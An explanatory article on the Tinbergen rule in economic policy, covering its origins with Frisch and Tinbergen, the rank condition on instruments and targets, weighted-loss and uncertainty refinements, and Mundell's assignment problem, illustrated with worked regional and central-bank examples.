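# The Tinbergen rule: matching policy instruments to separate market failures

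## What the rule says and where it came from

The Tinbergen rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, is a result in the theory of economic policy about how many separate policies a government needs. Central banking is a simple example. US law gives the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, two goals: maximum employment and stable prices. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. When the Federal Reserve raises the rate, borrowing costs more, so households and firms spend less. Firms that sell less raise prices more slowly and hire fewer people. The same fall in spending therefore lowers inflation and raises unemployment.

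In an overheated economy, one rise in the interest rate is enough because it cools prices and hiring together. It is not enough when inflation is too high and jobs are already getting scarcer. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025) describes roughly these conditions, with a labour market that was gradually cooling while inflation remained somewhat elevated. In September 2026 ABC News, in *Federal Reserve official says fighting inflation likely to be 'painful'* (2026), reported an official's warning that the bank might have to cause higher unemployment to beat stubborn inflation. That same month Harker (2026), in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down*, argued that the Federal Reserve had chosen price stability where its two goals conflict and should put that priority in writing.

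Suppose inflation and unemployment are both 4 percent, and the government wants to cut inflation to 2 percent while keeping unemployment at 4. Suppose also that each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point and raises unemployment by half a point. Raising the rate by four points would bring inflation down to 2 percent but push unemployment up to 6. Leaving the rate unchanged would keep inflation at 4 percent, and any rise of less than four points would leave both inflation and unemployment above their targets.

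A second lever could be a cut in the payroll tax that employers pay, with another tax raised to keep total spending the same. Workers become cheaper to hire, so firms hire more of them and charge a little less. If each step of the cut lowers both inflation and unemployment by half a point, then raising the interest rate by two points and cutting the payroll tax by two steps meets both targets. Each lever lowers inflation by one point, bringing it to 2 percent, and the tax cut offsets the unemployment caused by the higher interest rate.

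The general rule is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. A target is a variable that the policymaker wants to bring to a chosen value, such as the inflation rate. An instrument is a variable that the policymaker sets directly, such as a tax rate, a subsidy or a legal limit. Instruments are independent when their effects on the targets are not fixed multiples or combinations of one another. A cut in government spending would have made a poor second instrument in the example because it works much as more expensive borrowing does, lowering inflation and raising unemployment in about the same proportion. Instruments with proportional effects count as one. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) make the same point in *The theory of economic policy*, that a government may have enough instruments and still be unable to produce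 separate effects with them.

The rule does not assign each instrument its own target. In the example, both instruments affect both targets, so the right interest rate depends on the government's goals for both unemployment and inflation. Tinbergen thought one-to-one pairings were the exception, though politicians often pair a tax rate with the budget, the exchange rate with the balance of payments, and wages with employment.

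### Sorting the variables and turning the question round

A model of an economy is a set of equations linking quantities such as wages, imports, tax rates and prices. Tinbergen sorted these quantities into four groups: targets, instruments, data and "irrelevant variables". The data are quantities the policymaker cannot control, such as the size of the harvest or the world price of oil. The remaining variables are irrelevant only in the sense that the policymaker has no particular figure in mind for them. The model still needs them. House-building, for instance, is one of the channels through which a higher interest rate affects employment.

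How a variable is classified depends on who is deciding and what powers they have. In 1950 the Dutch government decided on general wage rises, so the wage level was an instrument. Where employers and unions settle pay, the wage level is an outcome. A finance minister sets tax rates, but a central banker has to treat them as data.

Once the variables are sorted, the same model can serve two purposes. An economist who wants to explain or forecast starts from known instruments and data and solves for the other variables, for example to estimate how much unemployment will rise if the central bank raises its rate by two percentage points. A policymaker chooses the values of the targets and solves for the instrument settings that would produce them. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, described this as an inversion, whole or partial, of the roles of known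 and unknown variables. The inversion is usually partial because only the targets and instruments switch roles, while the data are known in both problems and the irrelevant variables are unknown in both.

The rule comes from counting equations and unknowns. A model that explains an economy has as many of one as of the other. When the model is used to choose policy, the targets become known values and the instruments become unknowns. With two targets and one instrument, there is one more equation than there are unknowns, and in general no setting of the instrument meets both targets. Cornelisse and van Dijk (2006) write in *Jan Tinbergen (1903-1994)* that the numbers of targets and instruments must be equal for a well-behaved linear system to have a solution. Extra instruments do no harm, since they only give the government several ways to reach the same targets, so the rule usually calls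 for "at least as many" instruments as targets.

### Frisch, Tinbergen and Hansen

Tinbergen had trained as a physicist, and before the war he used economic models to work out the effects of given policies. He used his 1936 model of the Dutch economy to compare the remedies then proposed for the depression, which Kol and de Wolff (1993), in *Tinbergen's Work*, list as wage cuts, public works, more trade protection and devaluation. Devaluation came out best. But a government could not use this comparison of a few scenarios to find the combination of measures that would bring unemployment to a figure chosen beforehand.

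The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch took that step first. Dekker (2019), in *Entangled Economists*, tells the story from the two men's letters. In 1947 Frisch joined a United Nations sub-commission on employment and economic stability. Frustrated that it focused too narrowly on inflation, he wrote a series of internal memoranda on how to fit different policies together. In the most important one, from the spring of 1949, he treated prices, wages, taxes and subsidies as variables a government could choose to reach a good level of employment. Tinbergen (1974), in a memorial sketch of Frisch, traced the four groups of variables to this memorandum and called the policy problem a "partial inversion" of the problem of explaining economic change.

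Tinbergen faced the problem in practice as the first director, from 1945, of the Central Planning Bureau, the Dutch government's forecasting and advisory office. The country had a depleted stock of machinery and buildings, strong inflationary pressure, too few jobs and hardly any foreign currency. Fixing one problem could worsen another, since rebuilding factories required imported equipment, which used up foreign currency. In February 1951 the Social and Economic Council, a body of employers, unions and independent experts, unanimously adopted a report that Tinbergen had drafted. Its goals were close to a list of targets: high real national income, low unemployment, a deficit with other countries no larger than foreign gifts and loans could cover, and enough investment to equip the whole workforce.

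*On the Theory of Economic Policy* followed in 1952 and *Economic Policy: Principles and Design* in 1956. The first briefly sets out the scheme, including what follows when the numbers of instruments and targets differ. The second, by Kol and de Wolff's count, contains 21 example models, each for a different set of policy questions. Theil (1956), also titled *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, wrote that quite a few Dutch economists, not only econometricians, were already thinking in Tinbergen's terms.

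The rule carries Tinbergen's name, although much of the idea was Frisch's. Tinbergen (1952) openly acknowledged this in *A Comment to Guy H. Orcutt, ‘Toward Partial Redirection of Econometrics’*, saying that Frisch's memorandum had laid the foundations. Dekker attributes the uneven credit mostly to temperament. Frisch left his best work in memoranda that only insiders read, while Tinbergen published nearly everything, in a form that officials could use.

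Frisch and Tinbergen also disagreed about the use of fixed targets, which bears on how far to trust the rule. Frisch thought fixed targets primitive, because a government should not insist on inflation of exactly 2 percent if 2.1 percent would save a great many jobs. He wanted economists to interview the politicians in office, infer how much of one goal they would give up for another, and then compute the best policy. Tinbergen accepted the aim but doubted that anyone could carry it out soon. In *Problems of planning economic policy*, Tinbergen (1998) grants that the true problem is to maximize welfare over time, but defends fixed targets as a simplification that planners must make because they know so little. Frisch had the stronger argument in principle. If a government would accept a near miss, a shortage of instruments leads to a worse outcome but does not make the problem insoluble,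 so the strict form of the rule applies only to targets on which the government will not compromise.

Bent Hansen developed much the same scheme in Sweden at about the same time. A government committee on the value of money had asked him how taxes and public spending could secure full employment and stable prices together. His report came out in Swedish in 1955 and in English as Hansen (1958), *The Economic Theory of Fiscal Policy*, whose first chapter covers ends and means. Hansen was more cautious about counting means and goals than most people who now cite the rule. He considered equal numbers a rule of thumb, neither necessary nor sufficient. Some goals may need no instrument, such as full employment in an economy where wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it.

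### Counting instruments and correcting markets

People who cite the Tinbergen rule today often mean that each market failure needs its own instrument. That claim differs from the original rule and does not follow from it.

The rule about instruments and targets contains hardly any economics. It also applies to a shower with a single tap, which cannot deliver both a chosen temperature and a chosen flow. *The Old Theory of Economic Policy and the New Institutionalism* compares Tinbergen's approach to systems analysis in engineering, describing it as a way to organise what economists already know in order to steer something. The rule applies whether or not the targets are sensible. A government that wanted inflation at exactly 7 percent and bread at exactly two euros a loaf would still need two instruments.

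The version of the rule about market failures came later. A market failure occurs when private choices predictably leave society worse off than it could be. For example, the owner of the only ferry to an island may charge so much that it sails half empty, even though some of the people left behind would pay more than the small cost of the extra fuel needed to carry them.

A common source of market failure is an unpriced effect, or externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that the person causing it neither pays for nor is paid for. Suppose an evening's fire in a wood stove costs the owner 3 euros in wood, gives 5 euros' worth of comfort, and does 4 euros' worth of harm to the neighbours through smoke. The owner gains 2 euros by lighting it, but the street as a whole loses 2 euros. A corrective tax is a charge equal to the unpriced effect, here 4 euros a fire. It raises the owner's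 cost to 7 euros, so the owner no longer lights the stove on an ordinary evening. On a bitter night, when the fire is worth 10 euros, the owner still lights it, and the street as a whole gains too. A corrective subsidy works the same way for benefits to others.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep people from using if they haven't paid. A street lamp is the usual example. If a lamp costs 200 euros a year and each of ten households values it at 30, it is worth 300 to them together, but no household will buy it alone and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

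Using one instrument per market failure makes intuitive sense when the failures are clearly distinct. On a street that is both smoky and dark, for example, a tax on fires would not light the pavement. Failures are harder to count when one activity causes several harms. Smoke hurts the neighbours' lungs and dirties their washing, but if both harms rise and fall with the number of fires, a single tax equal to their sum deals with both. Tinbergen's rule doesn't specify which harms to add together and which to treat separately. Deciding that requires an argument about markets, particularly about which effects people can change separately.

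In climate policy, the answer determines whether a price on emissions is enough or whether research also needs support, because the inventor of a cheaper solar cell keeps only part of the invention's value. In AI policy, it determines whether a single measure, such as slowing down the leading developers, could deal with the dangers, or whether the race between firms and their underspending on safety research are separate failures that need separate remedies.

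## The mathematics of targets and instruments

Counting equations and unknowns is a quick check on a policy problem, but it does not detect instruments that duplicate each other. Writing the problem as a set of linear equations gives the exact condition, which a small invented example can illustrate.

A regional government wants more jobs and more homes. It can spend money on roads or on grants to housebuilders, both measured in units of 100 million euros. A unit of road spending employs 1,000 people on the roads and opens up land on which firms build 1,000 homes. A unit of grants pays for another 1,000 homes. Firms also build 1,000 homes for each percentage point of national economic growth, which the region cannot influence. Building 1,000 homes employs 1,000 builders.

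In Tinbergen's scheme, jobs and homes are targets, road spending and grants are instruments, and national growth belongs to the data. The amount of building work, through which roads and grants create some of the jobs, is an irrelevant variable. In thousands, building work equals roads plus grants plus growth, homes equal building work, and jobs equal roads plus building work. Substituting the expression for building work into the other two equations leaves one equation for each target:

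jobs = 2 × roads + grants + growth

homes = roads + grants + growth

Larger models reduce in the same way. Norton (1975), in *Problems in Economic Planning and Policy Formation in Ireland, 1958-1974*, sets out the general version. A model with M equations explains M variables, of which N are targets and the rest are irrelevant. Eliminating the irrelevant variables uses up one equation each and leaves N equations, as many as there are targets. Economists write these compactly as

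y = Az + Bu

where y is the list of targets, z the list of instruments and u the list of data. A is a matrix, a table of numbers with a row for each target and a column for each instrument. Each entry is the change in one target when one instrument rises by a unit while the other instruments and the data stay where they are. In the example, A has the rows (2, 1) for jobs and (1, 1) for homes. The 2 stands for the 2,000 jobs that come from a unit of road spending, half of them on the roads and half in the housebuilding that follows. B does the same for the data, and here both its entries are 1.

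In a linear model, the tenth unit of road spending is as productive as the first, which is rarely true in practice. The entries of A are slopes at the economy's current state, so they are reliable only for modest changes from it.

Macroeconomists still work with this model. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, write expected outcomes as a baseline forecast plus the changes in policy multiplied by a matrix of causal effects. The baseline forecast is Bu, the outcome if the government does nothing new. Their application to monetary policy has many more targets than instruments, because unemployment and inflation in each future period count as separate targets.

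Suppose the region wants 9,000 new jobs and 6,000 new homes, and forecasters expect the national economy to grow by 2 percent. Growth alone brings 2,000 of each. Roads and grants have to supply the other 7,000 jobs and 4,000 homes:

2 × roads + grants = 7

roads + grants = 4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives roads = 3, and then grants = 1. The region spends 300 million euros on roads and 100 million on grants.

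The general solution is z = A⁻¹(y − Bu), where A⁻¹, the inverse of A, converts desired changes in the targets into the instrument settings that produce them. In the example, its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The first column shows that to gain another 1,000 jobs and no more homes, the region should spend one unit more on roads and one unit less on grants. The settings also change with the data, even when the goals stay the same. If growth slows to 1 percent, policy has to supply 8,000 jobs and 5,000 homes, which requires three units of roads and two of grants. Grants alone make up the difference because a unit of grants has the same effects on jobs and homes as a point of growth.

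Governments have sometimes drawn up plans without solving for the instruments. Norton criticises Ireland's Second Programme for Economic Expansion, which was meant to run from 1964 to 1970, because its planners assumed output would grow by half over the decade and then looked for growth rates in each sector that added up to that total. They had net indirect taxes grow by half too, as though the government did not set them. The planners also assumed a much lower ratio of imports to output than an economists' formal model did, and this was one of the reasons given for scrapping the programme in 1968. Norton concludes that a list of objectives with no account of how to reach them is a statement of aspirations.

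### The rank condition

Leaving aside for now whether spending can be negative, roads and grants can produce any combination of jobs and homes, not only 7,000 and 4,000. On a chart with jobs on one axis and homes on the other, each unit of roads moves the region two steps along the jobs axis and one along the homes axis, because the roads column of A is (2, 1). Each unit of grants moves it one step along both. These directions are not parallel, so every point on the chart corresponds to some mixture of roads and grants.

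Now suppose a unit of roads brings a region 2,000 jobs and 4,000 homes, and a unit of grants brings 1,000 jobs and 2,000 homes. The rows of A are (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both instruments add two homes for every job, so they move the region along the same line. A target of 7,000 jobs and 14,000 homes lies on that line, and the region can reach it with three units of roads and one of grants, three and a half units of roads alone, or seven units of grants alone. A target of 7,000 jobs and 4,000 homes lies off the line. The jobs equation requires 2 × roads + grants to equal 7 and the homes equation requires the same sum to equal 2, so no combination of roads and grants can reach the target.

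The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The rank is 2 in the first region and 1 in the second. A government can reach any set of N targets exactly when the rank of A is N.

To see why, suppose first that the rank is N. The government can then pick N instruments with independent columns, leave any others at zero, and solve N equations for N unknowns. Because the columns are independent, there is exactly one solution for any set of targets. If the rank is smaller than N, some weighted sum of the targets stays fixed whatever the government does. In the second region, that sum is homes minus twice the number of jobs, which is always zero. It would have to be minus 10,000 for the region to have 7,000 jobs and 4,000 homes, so the government cannot meet both targets.

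The counting rule follows from this because the rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of columns, so with fewer instruments than targets the rank must be less than N. But the count is only a necessary condition, as the second region shows with its two instruments for two targets. Don (2004), in *How econometric models help policy makers*, calls the count the order condition and adds that a rank condition is needed for sufficiency. Acocella and colleagues state the full condition as linear independence of the instruments, though strictly only as many instruments as there are targets have to be independent.

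Adding instruments does not help if they all affect the targets in the same proportions. If the second region added a tax break for landlords that also brought two homes for every job, it would have three instruments but a rank of 1. For the same reason, the number of measures a government lists is a poor guide to how much it can control. Don mentions that an agreement between three Dutch parties in May 2003 contained about sixty economic measures. For an intermediate analysis, the Dutch planning bureau translated them into changes in about thirty variables of its model, so within that model they could have amounted to at most about thirty independent instruments.

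Delays can lower the rank too. A central bank that plans its interest rate for each of the next eight quarters appears to have eight instruments. But if a change in the rate takes two quarters to affect prices or employment, rates set in the last two quarters cannot affect any target before the plan ends, as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out. The columns of A for those two rates contain only zeros, so the bank has six useful instruments.

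A government with too few independent instruments can still succeed if its targets happen to be a combination those instruments can produce. Norton allows for this but expects it to be rare. Yuan and Miller (2013), in *Target Controllability and Time Consistency*, study a central bank with one interest rate and targets for both inflation and output. They find that the bank can reach both targets in the long run if and only if the targets satisfy the long-run Phillips curve, the equation that links inflation to how far output stands above its normal level. In their model, as long as people give next quarter's inflation almost as much weight as this quarter's, even high inflation brings only a small permanent gain in output. A bank that aims for low inflation and output well above normal will therefore generally miss both targets. The condition is the same whether the bank commits to a plan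 or decides afresh each period.

### Instruments that are nearly dependent

Two instruments can be independent but so similar that the difference between them is useless in practice, and rank does not measure how close they are. Suppose a third region has two kinds of grant, one for people who build homes and one for people who buy them. A unit of either brings 1,000 jobs, but a unit of builders' grants brings 1,000 homes and a unit of buyers' grants brings 1,010. The rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), so the rank is 2, but on the chart the two instruments point in directions less than a third of a degree apart.

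If the region wants 1,000 jobs and 1,100 homes, the equations have exactly one solution:

builders' grants = −9

buyers' grants = 10

The region should therefore pay house buyers a billion euros and tax builders 900 million. One unit of grants to builders would produce the same number of jobs and only 100 fewer homes. If the region cannot tax builders, it can spend at most one unit on buyers without exceeding its jobs target, which limits it to 1,010 homes.

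The answer is also very sensitive to the numbers in A. If a unit of buyers' grants really brings 1,020 homes, the billion-euro plan produces 1,200 homes, and the right settings would have been −4 and 5. A 1 percent change in one entry halves the size of the policy. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe a closely related problem with the usual way of computing optimal policy, which treats estimated effects as exact. When the estimated effects are small, this method produces large actions, and a little noise in the estimates changes them a lot. Here the gap between two effects is small, and the policy is similarly sensitive.

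Don found a real case in the 1980s while searching for the best policy with a simplified, linear version of the Dutch planning bureau's model. The optimum was to abolish employers' social security premiums and raise value added tax by the same amount. Both taxes widen the gap between what a worker costs an employer and what the worker can buy with the pay, so they have similar effects. The recommendation depended on a small difference between the model's estimates of how far each tax feeds through into wages. Don accepted that this difference might well hold for small tax changes but thought it unlikely to hold for such a large one. Tinbergen had hoped to prevent such results by setting limits on the instruments in advance.

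### Why one instrument per target is unusual

If each instrument affected only its own target, A would be diagonal, with zeros everywhere except on the line from top left to bottom right. Tinbergen considered this one-to-one pairing an exception. With four targets and four instruments, twelve of A's sixteen entries would have to be zero. In the region with roads and grants, this would require that new roads open up no land and that building homes employ no builders.

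Officials who assume a one-to-one pairing can miss their targets badly. Suppose one office in the first region sets road spending to create 7,000 jobs, ignoring grants, and arrives at 3.5 units. Another sets grants to produce 4,000 homes, ignoring roads, and arrives at 4 units. Together they produce 11,000 jobs and 7,500 homes. The correct figures, 3 units of road spending and 1 of grants, come only from solving both equations at once. Norton concludes that, in general, the whole set of targets determines the whole set of instruments, so those who set the instruments have to co-ordinate.

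### Triangular systems

Co-ordination is easier when certain entries of A are zero. Suppose the grants pay for prefabricated homes that a firm in another region makes and assembles, so they create no local jobs. The rows of A become (2, 0) for jobs and (1, 1) for homes. Only road spending affects jobs, so the transport ministry can set it at 3.5 units without asking what the housing ministry intends. Those roads bring 3,500 homes, so the housing ministry needs half a unit of grants to reach 4,000.

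Economists call such a matrix triangular, because all the entries on one side of the diagonal are zero. With more ministries, each one down the rows takes the earlier decisions as given and solves one equation for its own instrument. If two instruments affect each other's targets, the ministries in charge of them have to decide together, but later ministries can still decide after them. The economist Herbert Simon called this structure a causal ordering. Tinbergen valued it because it lets ministers decide separately without departing from the best policy.

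The ministry whose decisions affect the other's target should decide first. If the housing ministry went first, it would have to guess how many homes the new roads would bring. Raising the homes target changes only the grants, while raising the jobs target changes road spending and then grants. Tinbergen noted that most models contain some zeros, but a fully triangular economy is a special case, which Norton calls "peculiar".

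### Spare instruments, limits and ranges

If the first region adds job training, which places 1,000 people in work per unit and produces no homes, it has three instruments for two targets, and the equations have infinitely many solutions. With t units of roads, the region needs 4 − t units of grants and 3 − t units of training. It could use 3 units of roads, 1 of grants and no training, or 2 of roads, 2 of grants and 1 of training, or no roads, 4 of grants and 3 of training.

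Tinbergen called a policy with spare instruments "indeterminate" and one with too few "inconsistent", although the abstract of the 1952 article swaps the two terms, apparently by mistake. An indeterminate policy leaves room for another target. Total spending in the example is 7 − t units, so adding a budget target of exactly 500 million euros leaves only one solution, with 2 units of roads, 2 of grants and 1 of training. Governments often use more instruments than their stated targets require because they have further aims of this kind. Norton gives the example of spreading taxation over several taxes, which shares the burden more evenly and gives people less reason to avoid any one of them, and describes these aims as unstated targets.

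Spare instruments also help when another instrument reaches its limit. Suppose the region has too few road crews to spend more than 2 units on roads, and training is not available. Two units of grants then give the right number of homes but 1,000 too few jobs, while three give the right number of jobs but 1,000 too many homes. Road spending is in effect fixed, which leaves one instrument for two targets. With training available, the region can still reach both targets by spending 2 units on roads, 2 on grants and 1 on training. This is why Norton says that a government may need more than N instruments to reach N targets.

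Some limits are legal or physical, and others are political. Tinbergen observed that cutting money wages is almost impossible in industrial countries, and Norton notes that tradition or prestige may keep a government from moving its exchange rate beyond certain bounds. Tinbergen's remedy was to add an instrument or drop a target. For example, a country that can no longer balance its foreign payments by other means might take out a foreign loan.

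All of this assumes that the government wants to hit exact figures. Many real goals are minimums or maximums, and a government may then need fewer instruments than it has targets. If the region wants at least 7,000 jobs and at least 4,000 homes, 4 units of roads alone are enough. They bring 8,000 jobs and 4,000 homes and cost 400 million euros, the same as the exact solution. Even the region whose two instruments always bring two homes per job can meet these minimums with 3.5 units of roads, if it accepts 14,000 homes.

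A ceiling on a target can make the second instrument necessary again. Suppose that in the first region anything over 7,500 new jobs would draw staff away from the hospitals. Roads alone bring two jobs for every home, so reaching 4,000 homes that way would create 8,000 jobs, and the region needs grants as well. The acceptable mixtures of roads and grants now fill an area on a chart instead of a single point. The government needs a further criterion, such as lowest cost, to choose among them. Finding the best mixture is then a problem in linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such limits. The lowest cost is still 400 million euros, which the region can spend on any mixture from 3 units of roads and 1 of grants to 3.5 units of roads and 0.5 of grants.

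## Too few instruments, uncertain effects and several authorities

The exact settings for roads and grants depended on the government having enough instruments, knowing what each one did and setting them all itself. Real governments often lack at least one of these. The Dutch economist Henri Theil, as Acocella and colleagues recount, found four main difficulties that Tinbergen's theory had left unsolved: the data are uncertain, the model is uncertain, other decision-makers control some of the variables, and someone has to choose the target values. A government with too few instruments can also use Theil's way of handling target values to decide what to do.

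### Minimising a weighted loss

Suppose the region where a unit of road spending brings 2,000 jobs and 1,000 homes loses the power to pay grants. Policy still has to supply 7,000 jobs and 4,000 homes. The region needs 3.5 units of road spending to reach the jobs target and 4 units to reach the homes target.

Theil had the government minimise a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each outcome is. The usual form squares each miss, multiplies it by a weight for the importance of that target, and adds the results:

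loss = w₁(2z − 7)² + w₂(z − 4)²

The loss squares each miss, so a miss twice as large counts four times as much. With both weights equal to 1, the loss changes at the rate 4(2z − 7) + 2(z − 4) as z rises, which is zero at z = 3.6, where the loss is smallest. The region therefore spends 360 million euros on roads and gets 7,200 jobs and 3,600 homes. The loss is 0.2, compared with 0.25 if the region hits the jobs target exactly and 1 if it hits the homes target exactly.

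For one instrument with effects a₁ and a₂ on two targets t₁ and t₂, the best setting is

z = (w₁a₁t₁ + w₂a₂t₂) / (w₁a₁² + w₂a₂²)

If homes matter four times as much as jobs, this gives 3.75 units of roads, 7,500 jobs and 3,750 homes. The version for any number of instruments and targets, which Acocella and Di Bartolomeo (2005), in *Non-neutrality of economic policy*, set out, is

z = (AᵀWA)⁻¹AᵀW(y* − Bu)

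where y* is the list of desired values, W is a table of the weights and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. When there are as many independent instruments as targets, the weights cancel and the formula reduces to the exact solution, A⁻¹(y* − Bu). A government with enough instruments therefore never has to decide whether jobs matter more than homes, while a government that is short of them cannot avoid it.

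Losing one instrument also changes the best setting of the others. With grants available, the region spent 3 units on roads. If it still spent 3 units after losing the grants, it would get 6,000 jobs and 3,000 homes, for a loss of 2, ten times the loss at 3.6 units. Economists call the best outcome with every needed instrument the first best, and the best outcome with one missing the second best. A government that cannot levy a corrective tax has to reset its other instruments for the same reason.

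A shortage of instruments in one policy area need not affect another. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo describe a government with two unrelated problems, one with two targets and two instruments and the other with three targets and two instruments. Although the government has only four instruments for five targets, it minimises its loss by hitting the first two targets exactly and compromising only among the other three.

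The squared form treats 200 surplus jobs as just as bad as 200 missing ones, even in a region that would welcome extra jobs. Theil also allowed the loss to include the instruments, because governments may dislike large taxes or abrupt changes in spending. Adding z² to the equally weighted loss lowers road spending to 3 units. Each instrument included in the loss works like an extra target, so a government that includes them all always has more targets than instruments.

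### When effects are uncertain

Some kinds of uncertainty do not change the best policy. Suppose a policymaker wants to raise a target by 10, each unit of the instrument raises it by exactly 2, and outside events will add or subtract 3 with equal probability. The best setting is 5, as it would be without the outside events, because a different setting would shift both possible outcomes equally and leave them just as far apart. This result, called certainty equivalence, holds for a linear model, a squared loss and disturbances that simply add to the outcome. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) credits it to Herbert Simon and Theil.

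Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered uncertainty about the effect of the instrument itself. Say a unit of the instrument raises the target by either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The average effect is still 2, but now a setting of 5 produces either 5 or 15, and a bigger setting spreads the two outcomes further apart. For an average effect b with standard deviation s, a measure of spread that equals 1 in this case, the expected loss from aiming at y* is

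(bz − y*)² + s²z²

The first term is the squared gap between the average outcome and the target, and the second is the variance that the policy itself creates. Setting the slope to zero gives

z = by* / (b² + s²)

With b = 2, s = 1 and y* = 10, the best setting falls from 5 to 4. The outcome is then either 4 or 12, and the average squared miss is 20 instead of 25. The policymaker accepts an average outcome 2 below the target because the lower setting reduces the variance by more than it increases the square of the average miss.

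The best degree of caution depends on the ratio of the average effect, b, to its standard deviation, s. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, calculates that the best response is 80 percent as large as it would be under certainty when b is twice s, as in the example, and 50 percent as large when the two are equal. Williams was answering critics who said the Federal Reserve was doing too little about high unemployment and low inflation. In Williams's view, this criticism assumed that the bank knew exactly what its actions would do. The best policy in the estimated model was still strong, so uncertainty did not justify inaction.

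Caution also spreads policy out over time, because a central bank that removes only part of a rise in inflation has to deal with the rest in the next period. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* reports a 1998 finding by the economist Brian Sack that a policy rule ignoring this uncertainty would have moved American interest rates more aggressively than the Federal Reserve did. A rule that allowed for the uncertainty would have produced somewhat smaller moves.

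Brainard's conclusion depends on the instrument's strength being unrelated to everything else that moves the target. Suppose the instrument has an effect of 3 when outside events subtract 5, and an effect of 1 when they add 5. A setting of 5 then hits the target of 10 in both cases, so there is no reason to hold back. If outside events subtract or add 10 instead, the best setting is 6, which is bolder than the 5 that would be best under certainty. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) also finds that caution depends crucially on this independence. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* quotes the economist Glenn Rudebusch's summary that, with several uncertain parameters, "almost nothing can be said even qualitatively" about how the best rule changes.

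Another objection is that policymakers rarely know the probabilities. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) reviews the alternative of choosing the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. If the effect is between 1 and 3, the worst miss is smallest at a setting of 5, which involves no caution at all. If the effect is between −1 and 5, the setting should be zero, since any move might make the miss worse. Barlevy concludes that worst-case planning can lead to bolder or more cautious policy, depending on the model. Brainard's formula is therefore a good guide for a policymaker who has a rough idea of the odds and no reason to think the instrument's strength is related to other events, but it does not justify caution in general.

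#### Several instruments for one target

When effects are certain, a second instrument for a single target is redundant. When they are uncertain, it can reduce risk, just as savers reduce risk by spreading their money over several shares. Suppose a policymaker has two instruments, each with an average effect of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent. The best policy sets both at about 2.2 and reduces the expected loss from 20 with one instrument to about 11, because an unexpectedly weak effect from one often coincides with a normal or strong effect from the other.

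Adding a second instrument reduces the expected loss even if its effect is unreliable. If that effect has a standard deviation of 2, the best policy uses 3.3 units of the first instrument and 0.8 of the second, and the expected loss is about 17. Brainard found that in general the policymaker should use all the instruments, even with only one target. Under the rank condition, these two instruments count as one because both move the same target, but when their effects are uncertain, it also matters whether their errors are independent.

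The Federal Reserve can stimulate the economy by cutting its short-term interest rate or by buying bonds. In Williams's model, both work through the same channel, so any error about that channel affects them equally, and the effect of bond purchases is uncertain for other reasons too. Adding bond purchases to rate cuts therefore does not diversify the risk, and the best policy in the model is to buy bonds only once the interest rate reaches zero. The purchases should then make up only part of the stimulus that rate cuts can no longer provide.

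Caution also moderates the extreme policies that come from nearly identical instruments. In the region with separate grants for builders and buyers, hitting 1,000 jobs and 1,100 homes exactly meant taxing builders 900 million euros and paying buyers a billion. Suppose the region's estimates of the four effects have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 50 jobs or homes per unit. Minimising the expected loss then gives grants of about 47 million euros to builders and 57 million to buyers, which produce roughly 1,050 jobs and 1,050 homes on average. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that economists of the 1960s and early 1970s already recommended this kind of caution, but that most of the theoretical progress was for a single target. Their work extends the theory to any number of targets and instruments.

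### Pairing instruments with targets

Different authorities often set different instruments, and each authority watches one target. In the earlier example, two offices that each ignored the other's instrument overshot both targets. They might do better if they took turns observing the results and correcting their own instruments. That requires deciding which office should watch which target.

In the region with both roads and grants, suppose the transport office targets jobs and the housing office targets homes. Starting with no grants, the transport office spends 3.5 units on roads to reach its target of 7,000 jobs. Those roads bring 3,500 homes, which is below the housing office's target, so it adds half a unit of grants. The grants also create 500 jobs more than the transport office needs, so it cuts road spending to 3.25 units. The housing office then raises grants to 0.75 units. Each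 round halves the distance to the solution of 3 units of roads and 1 of grants.

If the offices swap targets, the transport office spends 4 units on roads to get 4,000 homes, which also brings 8,000 jobs, 1,000 more than the target. To remove the extra jobs, the housing office cuts grants to −1, a tax on builders. The tax reduces the number of homes by 1,000, so the transport office raises road spending to 5, and the housing office cuts grants to −3. Road spending rises to 7, then 11. The errors double each round, although the offices have the same two instruments and the same two targets as before.

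Each round multiplies the size of the error by the product of the two cross-effects divided by the product of the two direct effects. This ratio is (1 × 1) / (2 × 1), or one half, for the first pairing and 2 for the swapped pairing. If the two instruments have very similar effects, the error shrinks slowly even when the offices pair them correctly. With separate grants for builders and buyers, the ratio is 1/1.01, so the offices would need about 70 rounds to halve the error.

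Robert Mundell, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, raised this assignment problem for whole countries in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962). He considers a government that wants both full employment without inflation and a balance between its payments to and from other countries. It will not change its exchange rate or restrict trade, so it has only the interest rate and the budget left.

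Suppose the country has full employment but a payments deficit, and it uses the budget to correct the deficit. Higher taxes reduce spending, including spending on imports, so the deficit closes but people lose their jobs. The central bank then cuts the interest rate to restore employment. Spending and imports return to their old levels, and investors move capital abroad for better returns because the interest rate is lower. The deficit is now larger than it was at the start, so the next tax rise has to be larger too.

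With the opposite pairing, the central bank raises the interest rate until the deficit closes, and the government cuts taxes to restore employment. Imports again return to their old level, but the higher interest rate keeps attracting foreign capital, so the remaining deficit is smaller than the original one. Successive rounds bring the country to balance. Mundell adds that the result does not depend on the two authorities taking turns.

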